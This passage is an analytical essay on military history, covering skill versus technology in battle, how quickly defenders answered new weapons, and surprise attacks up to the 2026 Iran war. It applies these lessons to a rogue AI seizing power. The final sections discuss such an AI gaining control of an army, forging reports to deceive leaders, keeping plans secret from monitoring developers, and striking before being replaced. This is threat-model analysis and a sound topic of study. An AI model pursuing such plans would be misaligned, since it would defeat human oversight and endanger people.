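| American force | Iraqi defence | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions, warning | About 2 |
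| As in the real battle | Good positions, no warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Good positions, warning | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, warning | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Strung-out formation | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

Correcting one mistake barely helped the Iraqis, because the Americans could still exploit the other. With both corrected, the Americans lost over 70 percent of their vehicles. A thermal sight can pick out a tank through blowing sand, but not one that is below ground level. A tank in a proper hole can stay hidden until the attackers are close enough for its crew to see them, and at that range the sight gives the attackers much less of an advantage. The last row shows that the Americans needed skill too. When their formation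 arrived in small groups, it could not destroy enough of the defenders before coming within their view.

This simulation covers only one battle, and Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the model gave the improved Iraqis American-level skill in everything except the mistakes under study. Biddle also cites the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where a resident force playing the enemy with simulated Soviet-type tanks almost always beat visiting units with M1A1s. The resident force knows the ground far better than its visitors, which probably exaggerates the effect, but that record is hard to reconcile with the idea that better tanks are enough.

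Daryl Press, one of Biddle's critics, argued that either the technology or the skill would have produced a rout by itself. Biddle replied that Press was explaining why the coalition won so easily, whereas he was explaining why it lost so few people. Press's question is more useful for judging whether a technology can win a war. Biddle's simulations suggest that a competent Iraqi army would have inflicted much heavier losses on the coalition, but not that it would have held Kuwait. The coalition still had an enormous army, however, and Saddam Hussein remained in power after its victory.

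### The modern system

Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), extends the argument to land warfare since 1900. By the First World War, artillery and machine guns could kill anyone who stood in the open. Armies survived by adopting what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use the terrain for cover, and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Infantry, tanks and artillery make up for one another's weaknesses. Defenders set up several positions one behind another and keep reserves in the rear, so an attacker who breaks through the first line still has to fight the rest.

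If this is right, an army that leaves itself exposed suffers more with every improvement in weapons' range and accuracy, while an army that stays hidden suffers only a little more. New technology therefore widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but doesn't much change what happens when two skilled armies fight.

Biddle tested the theory with case studies, simulations and statistics. Neither the size of a country's economy, population or armed forces nor the quality of its weapons predicted victory well. But few records show how well each army used cover or coordinated its forces, so the statistics count against the rival explanations more than they confirm his own. They may also understate the value of an overwhelming advantage, because a government that knows it is hopelessly behind will often give in without fighting, and those cases are missing from the data.

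### When technology does overturn the balance

Andrew Krepinevich, a former Pentagon analyst, is a leading proponent of the idea of a "revolution in military affairs". His *Cavalry to Computer* (1994) counts as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century, which often increased military effectiveness tenfold or more.

The cannon may be the best case for his view. A besieged city in medieval Europe typically held out until its supplies ran low. In the 1420s, longer barrels, cheaper iron and better gunpowder made artillery powerful enough to break the walls, and many more cities fell to gunfire. An Italian observer wrote that guns could do in hours what had once taken days. Skill at defending a castle was no longer much use, so defenders had to come out and fight in the open. Rich rulers used artillery to subdue weaker neighbours and rebellious nobles, and then spent the extra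 revenue on more artillery.

Krepinevich (2002), in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, a report he wrote for the Pentagon in 1992, also cites Germany's victories from 1939 to 1942. Several countries had tanks, aircraft and radios, but on land only Germany worked out how to use them together, which gave it a decisive military advantage. He thinks the Gulf War was only an early glimpse of another revolution. In The National Interest, he compares the war to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where nearly 500 British tanks broke the German line within hours and their commanders, surprised by the success, had no plan for what to do next.

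Krepinevich and Biddle disagree less than their followers do. Krepinevich argues that a revolution requires new military systems, new ways of fighting and new organisations as well as new technology, and he expects monopolies to be short-lived. Cannon existed for almost a century before they transformed sieges. Biddle accepts that gross technological inferiority would be disabling in any era. They mainly disagree about how large the gap has to be before a skilled army with older weapons becomes helpless. The Iraqi and French cases can't settle that question for a superintelligence, which might open a much larger gap.

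### An AI that supplies the skill

Weisiger applies this history to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He expects it to bring real military advantages against badly prepared armies, but much smaller ones against an advanced military. Even a perfect strategist could not have made the Ardennes plan safe. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, in effect choosing at random among several options, so no amount of intelligence can guarantee a correct guess. An AI also cannot overcome a well-prepared defence by reasoning alone, though it might find the route through with the fewest losses.

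The point about unpredictability is sound but limited. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one and chooses by tossing a coin. An attack always succeeds on the unguarded side and succeeds 10 percent of the time on the guarded side. The attacker then wins 55 percent of the time, however clever it is. If better coordination raises its success rate on the guarded side to 80 percent, it wins 90 percent of the time, even though it still can't predict the defender's choice.

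Biddle's findings could also support a much more worrying conclusion than Weisiger's. If armies win through skill and coordination, and AI becomes better at both than any human staff, then AI could provide what most armies lack. It might spot every badly hidden tank and direct fire at it within seconds. In the simulations, a defender facing the full set of American technology had to avoid both mistakes, and a better attacker would presumably leave even less room for error. Skill would also be easier to spread, because once an AI can drive well, its developer can install copies in all its vehicles, whereas human crews need long training. However, the copies would all have the same blind spots, which Weisiger expects a motivated enemy to look for.

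Armed forces have begun to use AI in their headquarters. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), by the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith, reports that NATO declared its Maven system fully operational in August 2026, after exercises in which about 550 people used it. But faster analysis helps only if the organisation can act on it. An AI that spotted the German columns in the Ardennes would have done little for a French army that needed two or three days to carry out an order. In the Gulf, Krepinevich notes, the United States took nearly six months to connect its existing systems and achieved only a fraction of their potential. He expected simulations to speed up this kind of learning. AI could probably speed it up much more, but people would still have to accept new procedures and give up some of their authority.

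Robots would avoid many of those problems, but they have to be manufactured. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at RAND examine how AI might change several competitions, including the one between quantity and quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes an example from their report, in which 300 superb robot fighters meet 950 cheap drones, and each fighter is a match for nine drones. In the researchers' model, fighting strength is quality multiplied by the square of numbers. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The model favours numbers because it assumes that every aircraft can join the fight at once. It still suggests that production matters a great deal once both sides have competent machines. Weisiger reaches a similar conclusion from the war in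 Ukraine, where both sides keep finding ways to stop each other's drones. An AI-run force would constantly lose equipment, and the rate at which its factories replaced those losses would limit how fast it could fight.

The quickest way for an AI to upset the military balance would be to improve an existing army. Germany beat France in 1940 without better tanks, and a large country whose forces suddenly became much better coordinated might win just as quickly. Because this would not require a wonder weapon, it is one of the more plausible ways AI could change the balance. But the country would win with its whole army, and an AI acting for itself would first have to build an army or get control of one.

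## How fast defenders answered new weapons, from poison gas to Ukraine

A new weapon usually does best in its first weeks, while the other side is still working out how it works. In five well-known cases from the two world wars, defenders took between one month and about nine to counter the new weapon, and in a sixth case they never did.

| Weapon | First use | First effective answer | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
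| Chlorine gas at Ypres | April 22, 1915 | Wet cloths within two days; a treated hood for every British soldier in France by early July 1915 | About 11 weeks |
| German magnetic mine | September 1939 | New sweeping gear and demagnetised hulls, around February and March 1940 | 5 to 6 months |
| Window (radar-confusing foil) over Hamburg | July 24, 1943 | German fighters hunting without precise radar directions, by August 23, 1943 | About a month |
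| German radio-guided bombs | August 25, 1943 | Jammers on the right frequencies, between January and June 1944 | 5 to 9 months |
| V-1 flying bomb | June 13, 1944 | Guns on the coast with new radar and fuzes; share shot down rose from 43 percent in the first five weeks to 74 percent in mid-August and 83 percent at the end | 5 to 9 weeks |
| V-2 rocket | September 8, 1944 | None in flight | Never closed; the attacks ended after 200 days |

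How quickly defenders answered a weapon depends on what counts as an effective answer. When the Germans released chlorine again on April 24, Canadian soldiers breathed through wet cloths, which saved lives but made it hard to do much else while holding them. British bombers later dropped foil, called Window, that filled German radar screens with false echoes. On the first night, over Hamburg, the British lost only 12 of about 790 bombers. A month later, German fighters were joining the stream of bombers and finding their targets by eye, and the British lost more than 50 of about 720 aircraft sent to Berlin. Berlin was a longer flight, so the comparison overstates the German recovery. Airborne radar that could work despite the foil didn't reach German squadrons in large numbers until the winter.

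### From specimen to mass issue

Defenders usually have to capture or closely observe a new weapon, work out how it functions, improvise a fix, and make and distribute enough of it to matter. The British went through all these steps with the magnetic mine, which lay on the seabed and exploded when a ship's steel hull disturbed the magnetic field above it. Ordinary minesweepers, which cut the cables of floating mines, were useless against it. A ship hit one on September 10, 1939. In late November, Time's *At Sea Quiet but Fierce* counted 27 ships sunk by mines off England in a fortnight, and Time's *World War Black Moons* reported that the Port of London had closed for several hours.

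The Royal Navy suspected that the German mines were magnetic but had no proof until it recovered one. *Fighting the Secret Weapons* reports that on the night of November 22, sentries at Shoeburyness on the Thames Estuary saw a German aircraft drop an object near the beach. It was a mine, and a naval team under Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry defused it at low tide. According to the Australian War Memorial, the physicist Albert Wood and two assistants then took the fuze apart. The Navy could now cancel a ship's magnetism with an electric cable around the hull, and set the mines off by towing other cables behind wooden ships.

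The British took 74 days to get a specimen and roughly another three months to equip the ships. They diagnosed the mine quickly because they already knew the subject. The Engineer's *November 1945* notes that Britain had built a magnetic mine in the First World War and had studied the magnetism of ships before the Second. Britain could have been even better prepared. *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, from the official naval history, opens with a 1919 report that had urged consistent experiments on ways to destroy such mines.

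Defenders can lose months when they misjudge how a new weapon works or is supplied. In the autumn of 1943, American ships carried the first jammers against radio-guided bombs into the Mediterranean, but the jammers transmitted on the wrong frequencies. The Allies corrected this after recovering parts of the weapons. In June 1944, Allied bombers repeatedly attacked four "supply sites" that the Allies believed were feeding the V-1 launchers. *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of British home defence (1957), explains that the Germans were keeping the V-1s elsewhere, in underground depots. The Allies eventually dropped nearly 98,000 tons of bombs on targets linked to the V-1, about forty times the weight of explosive that the V-1 had delivered to London by then. Collier concludes that the results were not in proportion to the effort.

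### Shooting down the V-1

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead in its nose. British intelligence had followed its development, and the armed forces had planned belts of guns, balloons and fighters before the first one crossed the Channel. Even so, the defences destroyed slightly less than 43 percent of the bombs they observed in the first five weeks. The guns accounted for fewer than a tenth. The bomb flew too high for the light guns, and too low and fast for heavy-gun crews to aim properly. Gunners also had to stop firing whenever a British fighter legitimately entered their area.

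On July 13 Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded the air defences, decided to move all the guns to the coast, so that guns and fighters would have separate zones. He didn't ask the Air Staff, which disapproved and let him know that his reputation depended on the result. The heavy guns were ready by dawn on July 17. This move and another around the Thames Estuary involved 23,000 people, 60,000 tons of stores and 3,000 miles of cable.

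The defences destroyed half the bombs in the first week of the new arrangement and 74 percent in the third week of August. That share dropped to 62 percent the next week, then rose to 83 percent in the last few days before the launching crews left northern France. On August 28, only four of the 97 bombs that approached the country reached London.

Several improvements came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Gunners on the coast could use proximity fuzes, which made a shell burst near its target, whereas inland, shells that missed might have endangered people below. New American radar sets and aiming equipment arrived in large numbers, and the crews got better with practice. Engineers had also designed a portable platform for the faster-turning heavy guns, which normally needed a concrete base.

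Most of these devices existed before June 1944, and the British had been waiting for the radar since February. They therefore spent the nine weeks it took to reach 74 percent mainly on deployment, training and sorting out who could fire where. A defender who had to invent the fuze and the radar after the first attack would have needed far longer. Even with this head start, much of the damage came early. *The Flying Bomb*'s companion table, *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, counts 2,419 bombs that reached London during the whole campaign, 1,270 of them by July 15.

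### The Excalibur shell

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to a target using GPS. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian data on nearly 3,000 of these shells fired around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. The confirmed hit rate fell from 55 percent in January to 7 percent in July and 6 percent in August.

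The Ukrainians blamed Russian jamming, which is physically plausible. GPS signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are extremely weak when they arrive. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, puts them at around −127 dBm, and the signal of a Russian Zhitel jammer 30 kilometres away at between −53 and −56 dBm. Each increase of 10 dBm means ten times the power, so the jammer's signal is more than ten million times stronger. Encryption lets a receiver reject false signals, but a powerful jammer can still drown out the real one. Jamming also has drawbacks, because a powerful transmitter reveals its own position and interferes with friendly equipment.

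Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described a much faster decline in testimony to the US Congress. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), he said that Excalibur's "efficiency rate hitting targets" started at 70 percent and fell to 6 percent after six weeks. He credited his examples from Ukraine to Jack Watling, a RUSI specialist in land warfare.

The two accounts may not measure the same thing. Patt starts from the shell's first use in Ukraine, which probably came before the Ukrainian records begin. The Ukrainians counted observed hits, while Patt doesn't say how he or Watling defined efficiency. The Ukrainian figures also combine several fronts, and jamming may not have reached them all at the same time. If the hit rate on each of three fronts fell from 70 to 6 percent in six weeks, but jamming reached the second front two months after the first and the third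 two months after that, the combined rate would take five and a half months to fall to 6 percent.

The Ukrainian records are better evidence of the overall decline because they count actual rounds. However, the Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that nobody observed where many of them landed. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that don't use GPS, also became less effective. It is unclear why, so jamming may not explain the whole decline.

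A weapon can also recover after defenders find a way to counter it. In February 2023, the United States supplied Ukraine with JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into GPS-guided ones. The Post reports that their hit rate fell within weeks. The makers delivered a version more resistant to jamming in May, the Russians added more jamming over the summer, and the rate reached its lowest point in July. The hit rate still exceeded 60 percent for much of the year. A smaller American bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target almost 90 percent of the time despite the jamming.

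### Radio drones and fibre-optic cable

Small attack drones have gone through more rounds of countermeasures and adaptation than any other weapon in Ukraine. Most depend on a radio link to a pilot, which a jammer transmitting on the same frequency can break. Molloy describes how both sides adapted in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. In 2023 the drones mainly used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, so an army needed many more jammers to protect the same stretch of front. Early drones sent unprotected video, which let enemy soldiers with a portable receiver see where a drone was heading. Digital links that hop between frequencies made the video much harder to intercept.

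The next step was to remove the radio altogether. On March 7, 2024, the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented Russian drones that received commands through a hair-thin fibre-optic cable unwinding behind them. Jammers cannot interrupt this link. Molloy says the Ukrainians had copied the idea within a week, although an interviewee at one manufacturer told her his company built its first fibre-optic drone in 2022. At that time 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, and production only grew in 2024 and 2025. Copying the design was therefore much faster than obtaining enough fibre to use it widely.

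Defenders have had to stop fibre-optic drones physically, for example with shotguns or other drones. The cable can snag on trees, and the weight of the spool reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry. But the range has kept growing, from 15–25 kilometres in January 2026 to a reported 40–50 kilometres later. Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, writes that electronic warfare has made technological advantages in Ukraine "inherently temporary". That fits radio drones well, but more than two years after fibre-optic drones appeared, defenders still had only partial answers to them.

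Estimates of how long each round lasts range from about two weeks to a few months. David Axe, in an article for CEPA, an American policy institute, cites the drone analyst Samuel Bendett's estimate of two weeks to three months for the cycle of new drones and new defences. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told Axe that it typically takes a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Patt estimates that a radio lasts about three months before somebody has to reprogram or replace it, and that a new weapon stays at peak efficiency for about two weeks. These are informed impressions, and they describe cycles of different sizes. A unit may change frequencies in days, but fitting new cameras to a large share of an army's drones takes much longer.

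Axe gives an example of the larger kind. From October 2025, Russian armoured vehicles advanced under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. The Ukrainians switched many drones to thermal cameras, and average Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to four by the end of the year. Heavy Russian losses may also have contributed.

The cycle is this fast partly because the equipment is cheap and soldiers talk directly to the people who build it. Patt says Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones reached about 50 percent efficiency, while those that relied on companies and long supply chains struggled to reach 20 percent. Ukrainian officials complained to the Post about American bureaucracy when they needed Western weapons changed, though a US defence official said fixes had sometimes arrived within hours or days.

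### The V-2 and other failures

The V-2 was a ballistic missile that climbed out of the atmosphere and came down faster than sound. The British had largely worked out its design four weeks before the first one hit London, but this gave them no way to shoot one down. Collier's next chapter, *The Long-Range Rocket*, describes how members of the Polish resistance gathered pieces from German test launches, and how one of their leaders carried some of the pieces about 200 miles by bicycle to a secret pick-up by aircraft. Another test rocket landed in Sweden, and British engineers began reassembling the wreckage in July 1944. By August 10 the intelligence scientist R. V. Jones had correctly reported that the rocket weighed about 12 tons and its warhead about one ton.

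General Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, proposed filling a point on the V-2 rocket's path with shell fragments. His staff put the chance of success at one in 50 if the guns fired about 150 shells at each rocket. One scientific adviser thought it was one in 100, and another thought it was one in 1,000. In March 1945 a panel estimated that 400 shells per rocket might raise the chance to one in 30. Even at that rate, firing at all 1,115 rockets that fell on or near Britain would have taken 446,000 shells and stopped about 37 of them. The Chiefs of Staff decided against a trial.

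Attacking the launchers did not work much better. The crews fired from inconspicuous sites in and around The Hague, where bombing endangered Dutch civilians, and air attacks interrupted the launches for a few days at best. The crews left at the end of March 1945, largely because they feared capture by the advancing Allies.

Ballistic missiles are still hard to stop. RUSI's *Iskander* cites data showing that Ukraine had intercepted 227 of 939 Russian Iskander and Kinzhal missiles by October 24, 2025, or 24 percent. That average includes 18 days or nights, out of 345 attacks, when the defenders shot down all or most of the missiles.

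The V-2 was practically immune to countermeasures, but it did far too little damage to win the war. It killed about 2,700 people in Britain, or between two and three per rocket, and in January 1945 London's population was growing by 10,000 a week as people returned. Germany could not build and deliver enough rockets, and each carried only a ton of explosive.

Other answers came too late for many of the victims. British bombing killed around 37,000 people in Hamburg within ten days of the first use of Window, well before the German night fighters recovered. A guided bomb sank the Italian battleship *Roma* and killed more than 1,200 of its crew 15 days after the Germans first used such weapons. Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, and the gas masks that worked against chlorine gave only partial protection because mustard gas also burned the skin.

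### A weapon that leaves no time for study

The defenders in these cases could learn because the attacker had to keep using the weapon. Ships hit magnetic mines for ten weeks before the British found one they could take apart. Of the countermeasures in the table, only the wet cloths at Ypres would have come in time against a weapon that achieved its purpose in a week. Against such a weapon, defenders would have only what they had prepared beforehand, whether a specific defence or a general precaution such as spreading out their forces. The speed of past countermeasures therefore gives little reason for confidence about an attack that is over in hours.

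The first V-1 attack gives some reason to doubt that an attack meant to win before anyone could respond would go to plan. The Germans intended to fire about 500 V-1s on the first night. Two-thirds of their launching sites had never fired a trial shot, safety equipment was missing, and they launched only ten, of which four reached England. Three days later they fired 244 at London, but an attacker who needed to win before anyone could respond might not get a second attempt. More testing would help, but tests can reveal the weapon, as V-2 tests did to the Polish resistance.

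The familiar cases are also a biased sample. They exclude weapons that ended a conflict immediately, because there was no response to time, and they seldom include weapons that failed immediately. Most of the cases here come from long wars between industrial powers with good laboratories, and the side that found the countermeasure often wrote the history. Weaker defenders have done much worse. In December 1935, Italy began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian troops who had few masks and almost no protective clothing. Italian forces captured the capital five months later, before Ethiopia had found any effective countermeasure. Italy also had aircraft, artillery and a large modern army, so the gas did not win that war alone.

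## Surprise attacks from Port Arthur to Iran and what they settled

Defenders have the least time to respond when they do not know a war is about to start. Several countries have tried to exploit this by opening a war with a surprise attack. Six of the best-known attempts had very different results.

| Attack | Losses in the first days | What survived | A year later | A decade later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
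| Japan on Port Arthur, February 1904 | Two Russian battleships and a cruiser damaged | Most of the squadron and the Russian army | Japan held the port, but the war went on | Japan still held the port and had annexed Korea |
| Germany on the Soviet Union, June 1941 | About 1,200 aircraft on the first day | The government, millions of reservists, much of the industry | German armies were deep inside the country but had failed to take Moscow | Germany had lost the war and was divided |
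| Japan on Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Four battleships sunk, four damaged; 188 aircraft | The aircraft carriers, fuel stores and repair yards | Japan had lost four carriers at Midway and was losing Guadalcanal | Japan had surrendered and was still under occupation |
| Israel on Egypt, June 1967 | Nearly 300 Egyptian aircraft in about three hours | The Arab governments and their Soviet supplier | Israel held the Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights | Israel still held most of this land, after another war |
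| Egypt and Syria on Israel, October 1973 | Most of the forts on the Suez Canal; over half the tanks in the Sinai | The air force and the reserves | Egypt held both banks of the canal; Syria had regained a small strip | Egypt had the whole Sinai back by treaty; Israel kept the Golan |
| Russia on Kyiv, February 2022 | Many fixed radars and air-defence sites | The government, the army, most aircraft | Russia had left the Kyiv region and held under a fifth of Ukraine | Not yet known; the war continued in 2026 |

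Japan won the war it began with a surprise attack on Port Arthur, but the attack itself contributed little to the victory. Japanese destroyers hit three ships, and the Russians repaired all of them within months. Japan needed 11 months to capture the port and 19 to win the war, by which time it was running short of money and trained men. Egypt also gained from its surprise attack in 1973, even though Israel had crossed the Suez Canal and surrounded an Egyptian army within three weeks. The shock of the first days helped to start the negotiations that returned the Sinai.

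In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, the Israeli scholar Azar Gat (2024) lists every attempt in the twentieth century to open a war by surprise. He finds 13, including the first five in the table, and concludes that all of them caught the victim unprepared. But by a rough count, only four of the attackers had what they wanted ten years later: Japan in 1904, China against India in 1962, Israel in 1967 and the Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Six failed, including Argentina in the Falklands and Iraq against both Iran and Kuwait, and three had mixed results. Two of the four successes were fairly easy. China stopped after a month and gave back much of the land it had taken, and the Czechoslovak army did not fight.

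In *The Allure of Battle* (2017), the historian Cathal Nolan argues that battles have rarely decided wars between great powers. Mandel's *Book Review* (2018) quotes his view that most of these wars ended through "grinding exhaustion". Prussia's quick nineteenth-century victories are exceptions, but the New York Journal of Books review of *The Allure of Battle* notes that even the Prussian commander, Moltke, thought them unlikely to recur. Nolan's argument fits 1941 well, when both victims of surprise attack had enormous reserves of people and industry. It is less informative about small countries, or about an attack that could destroy such reserves at the outset.

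### What surprise is worth in battle

Surprise nonetheless helps attackers greatly in battle. Barton Whaley, an American researcher on deception, collected data on more than 160 military operations between 1914 and 1967. He listed five things an attacker can hide: whether it will attack, when, where, with what strength and in what style. Of the 50 operations in which the attacker hid at least three of these, 17 went far better than the commander expected and one ended in defeat. Of the 59 operations without surprise, one went far better than expected and 35 ended in defeat. Excluding the most extreme tenth of cases, defenders suffered about 5.3 casualties per attacker casualty when surprised, and 1.1 when not.

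These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Whaley's sample contains too few ordinary battles, and a general who can hide an attack is probably good at other things too. Estimates in this field depend heavily on the sample. *Military Deception in Focus*, which uses 40 randomly chosen battles, finds deception in 30 to 53 percent of operations, while earlier estimates exceeded 80 percent. Whaley also scored operations, not wars, so the first weeks of the German invasion of the Soviet Union would count as a great success even though Germany lost the war.

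### Why warnings fail

Secrecy explains less of this success than one might expect. Whaley found that the victims had received some fairly specific warning in every case of surprise he examined in detail. The political scientist Richard Betts reports the same pattern in *Surprise Attack* (1982) for Pearl Harbor, Korea and three Arab-Israeli wars. Stalin had abundant warning in 1941 but thought he could avoid an attack by not provoking Germany. Betts thinks getting leaders to act on a warning is harder than collecting one.

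Armies massing on a border are hard to hide, but leaders can usually find an innocent explanation for them. American officials believed Iraq was bluffing before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Soviet Union claimed its troops were on exercise before they invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1973, Israeli intelligence thought Syria was building up its forces because it feared an Israeli attack.

War is also rare, so most alarms from even a good warning system will be false. Suppose that war breaks out on one day in 5,000, and that analysts raise the alarm before 99 percent of wars and on only 1 percent of peaceful days. Fewer than 2 percent of their alarms would precede a war. A leader who ignored every alarm would be right nearly every time, but could lose an air force when a real attack came.

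Attackers' waiting until the victim is off guard could explain much of the perfect record, though Gat rejects this objection. An attacker that loses little by postponing has many chances to pick a good day. Gat identifies a partial exception in 2022, when American intelligence publicly predicted the date of the Russian invasion and was off by two days. He suspects that it had a senior source inside the Russian leadership. Ukraine's government still doubted that a full invasion was coming, but its forces moved many aircraft and mobile air-defence units shortly before the missiles arrived.

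### Why it worked in 1967

Israel's attack on June 5, 1967, is the best example of winning by surprise. Israel kept only 12 of its about 200 combat aircraft at home. The rest flew low, in radio silence, and reached Egypt at about 8:45 a.m. local time, when the dawn patrols had landed and many officers were on their way to work. They bombed the runways so that Egyptian aircraft could not take off, then destroyed the aircraft on the ground. Israeli ground crews could prepare a returning aircraft to fly again in about ten minutes, so a small force could fly as many missions as a much larger one.

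Egypt's air power depended on a few hundred aircraft, parked in the open at bases that Israel had studied and rehearsed attacking for years. Few military targets are so concentrated and fragile. The Israeli army was also ready to exploit the success of the air attack. On the second day, the Egyptian command ordered a general retreat from the Sinai, which turned a defeat into a rout. Israel wanted to remove a nearby threat and did not try to govern Egypt.

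Israel was also lucky in its 1967 air attack on Egypt. A Jordanian radar station detected the aircraft and sent a warning, but the Egyptians had just changed their codes and could not read it. Egyptian anti-aircraft gunners had orders to hold their fire because their commander-in-chief was in the air.

Israel had special bombs for breaking up runways, but its aircraft were French models that many countries could buy, so its victory did not depend on a wonder weapon. The victory disarmed the losers only briefly. The Soviet Union replaced most of Egypt's aircraft within about a year, and Egypt built concrete shelters for them, so Israel could not repeat the attack in 1973.

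### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, two days before a planned round of nuclear talks between Iran and the United States. It killed the heads of the armed forces and the Revolutionary Guards, along with several nuclear scientists. Agents inside the country attacked air defences with drones, much as Ukraine had used smuggled drones against Russian bombers 12 days earlier. Iran fired missiles at Israel that night and quickly replaced its dead commanders. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months later, so they evidently did not think the matter was settled.

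The new war began on February 28, 2026. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior figures, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The attackers relied heavily on Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data to suggest targets. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

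In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay for Noema, the defence analyst John Arquilla gives an average of about 500 targets a day over the opening weeks. He calculates that this left just under three minutes per target, though several teams working in parallel would have had longer. On the first day, a strike killed about 150 people, including 120 children, at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard site. Arquilla blames data that predated the school and that nobody checked against recent satellite images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

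Six weeks of heavy bombing did not produce a settlement. The two sides signed a memorandum on June 17 that gave them 60 days to end the war and agree on Iran's nuclear programme. According to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026), the truce held for little more than a week. In late August, Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) described the nuclear question as unresolved. ABC News reports that by late November the talks had stalled, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was claiming attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. On December 3, CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that the American military was protecting ships there, but that Iran said its mines were still hitting tankers. A day later, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on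 demands to end war* reported that Iran was still insisting on its demands.

Arquilla sees this as another in a long series of failed attempts to win by bombing alone, and argues that AI will not change the pattern. He thinks AI is far more useful for supporting troops, planning supplies and predicting when equipment will need repairs. On March 6, Trench Art's *The Air War On Iran Is A U.S. Success* (2026) called the campaign a quick military success "with a few key caveats". That was fair for the first week, when the attackers had killed much of Iran's leadership and were bombing the country almost at will. But the article also warned that victories from air power alone tend to be fleeting. The two writers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since Trench Art's article is judging the damage and Arquilla is judging the result.

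A different explanation is that the bombing was effective but its political direction was poor. Funderburke, a critic cited in Small Wars Journal (2026), complains of "a political objective that has shifted repeatedly". Better strategy might have got more out of the same strikes, but even faster targeting could not easily have made the strait safe. The attackers would have to find nearly all of Iran's mines, missiles and drones, whereas Iran needs to hit only an occasional tanker to frighten away shipping companies. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) similarly distinguishes America's war of destruction from Iran's war of disruption. The bombing also depleted American weapons stocks. Outside the Beltway's *What the Iran War Has Taught Us* quotes the strategist Eliot Cohen's estimate that the United States used more than a quarter of its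 supply of certain key weapons.

### Killing the leaders

An attacker who cannot destroy all of a country's weapons may hope to kill the few people who can order their use. Iran is strong evidence against relying on this. The attackers killed Khamenei, who had ruled for 36 years, at the start of the war, but The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026) shows his son Mojtaba in his place by November. A state with deputies and rules for succession can usually find a replacement, and killing a leader removes someone who could have ordered a surrender.

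Movements built around one person are more vulnerable to that person's death. Angola's long civil war ended within six weeks of rebel leader Jonas Savimbi's death in February 2002, although his forces were already close to defeat. Russia may have hoped for something similar in 2022, when it landed troops at an airport near Kyiv on the first day of its invasion. The Ukrainians kept it from using the airport to fly in a larger force, and President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in the city.

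Deceiving leaders can be more effective than killing them. In June 1954, the CIA sent a few hundred Guatemalan exiles across the border, far too few to defeat the army. It also sent a handful of aircraft over the capital and broadcast radio reports of a large and victorious rebel force. President Jacobo Árbenz could not tell how serious the invasion was, his officers feared that American troops would follow, and he resigned after nine days. The bluff worked largely because the United States could have invaded. An AI with no army might forge such reports better, but it would have more trouble making a threat of invasion credible.

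### Limits that might not apply to a machine

Human attackers have to share their plans. If each person who knows a plan has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, a plan known to ten people stays secret 99 percent of the time, and one known to 5,000 people less than 1 percent of the time. An AI might need very few human accomplices, although its developers may be monitoring it and its suppliers will see what it orders. But better secrecy might improve its chances less than these numbers suggest, because most of the surprise attacks in Gat's list succeeded despite leaks. Secrecy would matter more in a disarming nuclear strike, which a single leak could ruin.

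Patience could be a bigger advantage for a machine. Armies cannot stay ready to attack indefinitely, and governments worry that an opportunity will pass. Over two-fifths of the operations in Whaley's data started late, and false alarms preceded 17 of his 102 surprises but only 3 of the 61 operations without surprise. A machine could wait for years, or cause false alarms until the defenders stopped reacting to them. It would lose this advantage if it had to act soon, before a rival AI did or before its developers replaced it.

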